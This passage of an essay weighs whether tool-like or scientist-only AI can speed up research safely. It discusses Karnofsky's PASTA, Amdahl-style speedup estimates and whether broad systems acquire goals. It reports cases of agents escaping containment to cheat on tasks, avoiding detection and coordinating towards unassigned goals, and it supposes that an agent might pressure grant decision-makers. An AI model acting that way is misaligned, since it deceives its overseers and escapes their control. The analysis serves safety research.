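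To keep tools under control, Aguirre suggests proving mathematically that a program has a safety property, such as that people can always shut it down. Tegmark, Bengio and others have explored this idea. Programmers can already do this for simple properties of short programs, and the provers of 2026 should make longer proofs practical. But someone still has to state the property correctly in formal language, and mathematicians have made mistakes even when formalizing famous conjectures.

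### Automating all of a scientist's work

Holden Karnofsky, whose definition of transformative AI is the basis for the tenfold threshold, thinks the decisive benefits require more than tools. His 2021 *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* describes a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA, which is AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

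His reasoning resembles Amdahl's. Computers already help with innovation, but it also depends on the number of human minds, which grows slowly. If AI could do everything that researchers do, including making more and better AI, new ideas would lead to more AIs doing research, which would produce more ideas. If even one essential step still required people, the number of people would limit the pace of innovation.

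Karnofsky allows that PASTA could be a collection of specialised systems rather than a single agent, with some AIs managing the work of others. This is close to Drexler's picture, but Karnofsky is more worried than Drexler about what goals the systems would learn. If a system received good feedback whenever its work gave it control of more electricity, it might start to seek electricity for its own sake, and its developers might not notice until it was very capable.

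The case for PASTA is strongest when the goal is a self-reinforcing acceleration of all technology. It is weaker when the goal is a single medical treatment, because even a complete set of AI scientists would have to wait for patients to respond.

### Steps that require an understanding of people

Hubinger's proposal suggests that we could sort the remaining steps of research by how much each one depends on predicting what people think and do.

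| Step | What the work requires knowing about people |
|---|---|
| Generating and screening candidates | Almost nothing |
| Designing a laboratory experiment | Little beyond safety rules and budgets |
| Running a robot and analysing its measurements | Almost nothing |
| Designing a clinical trial | Whether patients will enrol and keep taking the drug |
| Choosing a problem | Which results others would value and use |
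| Applying for money or approval | What funders and committees will accept |
| Publishing | What reviewers are likely to doubt |
| Managing a team | Members' skills, motives and disagreements |

AI can already do several of the steps near the top in sequence. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes AI systems connected to automated laboratories that propose hypotheses, design and run experiments, process the results and start again. This work needs little knowledge of people, but the systems often have a lot of such knowledge because developers usually build them on general language models.

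Bengio and colleagues think even a system with goals might be safe enough for such work if its knowledge and possible actions were limited to one domain, such as operating a drug discovery robot. They add that several narrow systems might still work together against their users.

People could keep doing the steps near the bottom of the table. Zitnik proposes a similar division for biomedicine, in which scientists choose the experiments while AI checks hypotheses against the results and records which hypothesis led to each one.

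The loss of speed depends on how long the human steps take. Suppose that in both invented fields, 15 of the original 100 days go to work that depends on understanding people, and AI does all the other thinking instantly. For the middle column, suppose also that better methods cut the laboratory field's physical work from 50 days to 10.

| Who does the 15 days of work with people | Laboratory field | Laboratory field, less physical work | Field of pure thought |
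|---|---|---|---|
| People, at their old pace | 1.5 | 4 | 5 |
| People, twice as fast | 1.7 | 5.7 | 8 |
| An agent, instantly | 2 | 10 | 20 |

No column can reach a tenfold speedup if people stay in charge of these steps. The 15 days are an assumption, but the true share may not be small, since US professors expect to spend seven hours raising money for every 20 hours of research.

The last row's assumption about agents is also optimistic, because even an agent that wrote a perfect grant application would have to wait for a decision. It could shorten the wait by pressuring the people who decide, but that kind of influence is part of what makes a deceptive system dangerous.

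The loss in years is the same in all three columns. If a cure would take 30 years with present methods, leaving 15 percent of the work to people at the old pace, instead of giving it to an agent, would delay the cure by 4.5 years. For a disease that kills a million people a year, that is 4.5 million deaths. A one in a thousand chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone alive amounts to about eight million expected deaths. Delaying cures for two such diseases would cause slightly more deaths than that, but far fewer than a one in a hundred chance of catastrophe. Aguirre replies that people who wait can still build more powerful systems once they are safe, whereas a catastrophe could be permanent. That is a strong argument for humanity as a whole, though it does not help patients who die in the meantime.

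### Whether broad skills bring goals

Having many skills is different from pursuing goals. A chess program has one skill and pursues the goal of winning. Bengio and colleagues say that a language model trained only to predict human text can discuss almost any subject but has no goal of its own. It is harder to say whether a system could do most scientific thinking without having goals.

Developers usually turn a text predictor into a useful assistant by rewarding answers people approve of, and Bengio and colleagues argue that this gives the model goals. LawZero adds that a model may also pick up human drives from the text it imitates. Training on long projects could strengthen the effect, because it rewards whatever leads to success months later. More fundamentally, Hubinger argues that a model able to identify the best action in a given situation probably has to search through possible plans,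 so developers may struggle to separate a predictor from a planner.

People can also turn a predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next, carrying out its answer and reporting the result. A company would have reason to automate this loop, since its researchers would no longer have to make each decision. Drexler argued that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, while Bengio and colleagues think competition favours more autonomous systems. The general agents that companies now sell to scientists fit the second view better, although scientists still set those agents' goals.

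On the other side, Drexler gives the example of machine translation. A translation system may need wide knowledge of the world to choose the right word, but its task is still only to translate. LawZero likewise holds that a system can understand the world to any depth and scope without having preferences about what happens in it.

Bengio and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this of Scientist AI. It would favour simple theories by halving a theory's initial probability for each extra bit needed to write it down. If a hidden agenda took ten extra bits to describe, a theory containing it would start out 1,024 times less likely than the same theory without it, and a real agenda would probably take many more bits. However, this reasoning applies to an ideal calculation. A real neural network only approximates that calculation and could have flaws that the ideal lacks.

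Even a system without goals can influence events through its forecasts. If it predicts that a vaccine project will fail, funders who trust it may withdraw their money and cause the project to fail. If it had predicted success, their money might have made the project succeed, so either forecast could come true. Bengio and colleagues would instead ask the system how likely the project would be to succeed if nobody saw its answer.

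Broad systems do not seem to need goals in principle, but the usual ways of making them useful tend to add goals. Evidence from current agents supports this concern. Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) that agents had recently escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals that nobody had given them, such as launching cyberattacks. This behaviour is deceptive, but it does not establish that the agents had the long-term plans for power that Carlsmith describes.

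### How much speed is enough

Many people who want AI to help science have a more specific aim than speeding up all of it tenfold. A government might want a vaccine platform, a tested way of making vaccines that developers can adapt to a new virus by changing one component. If the platform would take 15 years with present methods and the government wants it in ten, the project must go 1.5 times as fast. By Amdahl's formula, tools that make half of the work three times faster would be enough. If the tools covered less than a third of the work, the project would miss the deadline no matter how much they sped up that part.

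The finished platform would also shorten later projects. Suppose a new vaccine normally takes eight years, six of them spent developing and testing a way to make and deliver it. With an accepted platform, only two years would remain, a fourfold speedup without further help from AI. The mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 likewise built on years of earlier work on the method.

Hubinger similarly thinks STEM AI, a system limited to science, might be a perfectly acceptable substitute for general AI if people want advanced AI mainly for benefits such as cures.

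Some people want advanced AI so that it can help make later AI systems safe. LawZero expects Scientist AI to contribute to safety research. Hubinger thinks STEM AI would contribute very little, because a system that avoids thinking about people cannot help researchers study whether an AI shares human aims. STEM AI could still help researchers invent better computer chips, which would make powerful agents easier to build without making them easier to control.
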